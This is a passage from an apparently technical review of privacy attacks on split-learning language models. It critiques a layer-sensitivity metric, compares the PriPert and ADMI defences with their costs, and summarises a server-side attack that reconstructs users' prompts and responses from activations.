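where J is the layer's Jacobian and σᵢ are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. θᵢ is the angle between the error, carried back through J, and the i-th eigenvector. The average is over random errors.

In the first five blocks of Falcon3-1B, a small language model, PAF ranged from 0.116 to 5.281. The same kind of layer could score very differently across models. The first block's normalisation layer scored 7.501 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.328 in Falcon3-1B. Activation functions scored low in all four models tested, so Fan and colleagues call them weak links. Replacing them with layers that do nothing made the model's output meaningless.

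These rankings are doubtful because the formula doesn't always measure how much a layer amplifies error. If a layer multiplies one number by a, working backwards divides any error by a, but the formula gives a PAF of a/√(a² + 1), which rises with a. When a = 0.1, the error grows tenfold, but PAF is only about 0.1. Fan and colleagues say that activation functions often have slopes near zero, so the formula may be why these functions score low.

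Their own check also contradicts their expectation that the attack would improve most when they removed a high-PAF layer. They bypassed one layer at a time, and the reported correlations between a layer's PAF and the attack's improvement were negative, from −0.59 to −0.81.

### What PriPert costs

Fan and colleagues propose PriPert, a defence that zeroes activations according to their estimated effect on reconstruction. The table compares it with zeroing the smallest activations, using Qwen3-30B on general questions. Precision is the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct. GPT-4o scored the accuracy and completeness of the model's answers from 0 to 4.

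| Activations zeroed | Precision, smallest zeroed | Precision, PriPert | Answer score, smallest zeroed | Answer score, PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.95% | 92.67% | 3.51 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 97.38% | 47.80% | 1.95 | 2.73 |
| 90% | 45.83% | 19.45% | 1.47 | 2.17 |

PriPert did better on both measures at every level, but halving the attacker's precision still lowered the answer score by about one point out of four. The full drop is unclear because the comparison doesn't include a score for undefended answers. PriPert also took the client 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.0 for ordinary zeroing.

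An attack that compared only the entries the client left intact might recover more, much as Luo and colleagues accounted for Soteria's zeros by copying them. Fan and colleagues' attack compares activations by cosine similarity, which the zeros can distort, although they argue that it ignores them. Suppose the true activations are (3, 4) and the client sends (3, 0). The true input then has a similarity of 0.6, while a wrong input with activations (3, 0) has a similarity of 1.

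### Prompts and responses

With a U-shaped split, the server can also try to recover the model's answers during inference. The attack in *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) uses the activations at both cuts and no gradients. The server guesses the response by running its own output through the original pretrained version of the client's last layers, which fine-tuning usually changes only slightly. It guesses the prompt with an inverter trained on 50 similar texts. It then refines both guesses by matching the activations from the client's first layers, working on 50 tokens at a time to keep the search manageable for long texts.

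Across three models and three datasets, the reconstructions' average BLEU scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.985. BLEU measures overlap in word sequences, and 1 is an exact match. Gu and colleagues' defence, ADMI, trains the client's last layers to differ from the pretrained ones. It also penalises an upper bound on the mutual information between the input and the activations the server receives, which MINE does not provide.

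On financial questions with Llama3.2-3B, ADMI cut the attack's score from 0.868 to 0.017, while METEOR, a measure of answer quality, fell from 0.560 to 0.516. On general questions, the same model's METEOR score fell 30%, from 0.220 to 0.155. Protection was weaker for Qwen2.5-7B on those questions, where the attack still scored 0.270. The attack relies on the original pretrained layers, so a server that could estimate how the client's layers had changed might do better.
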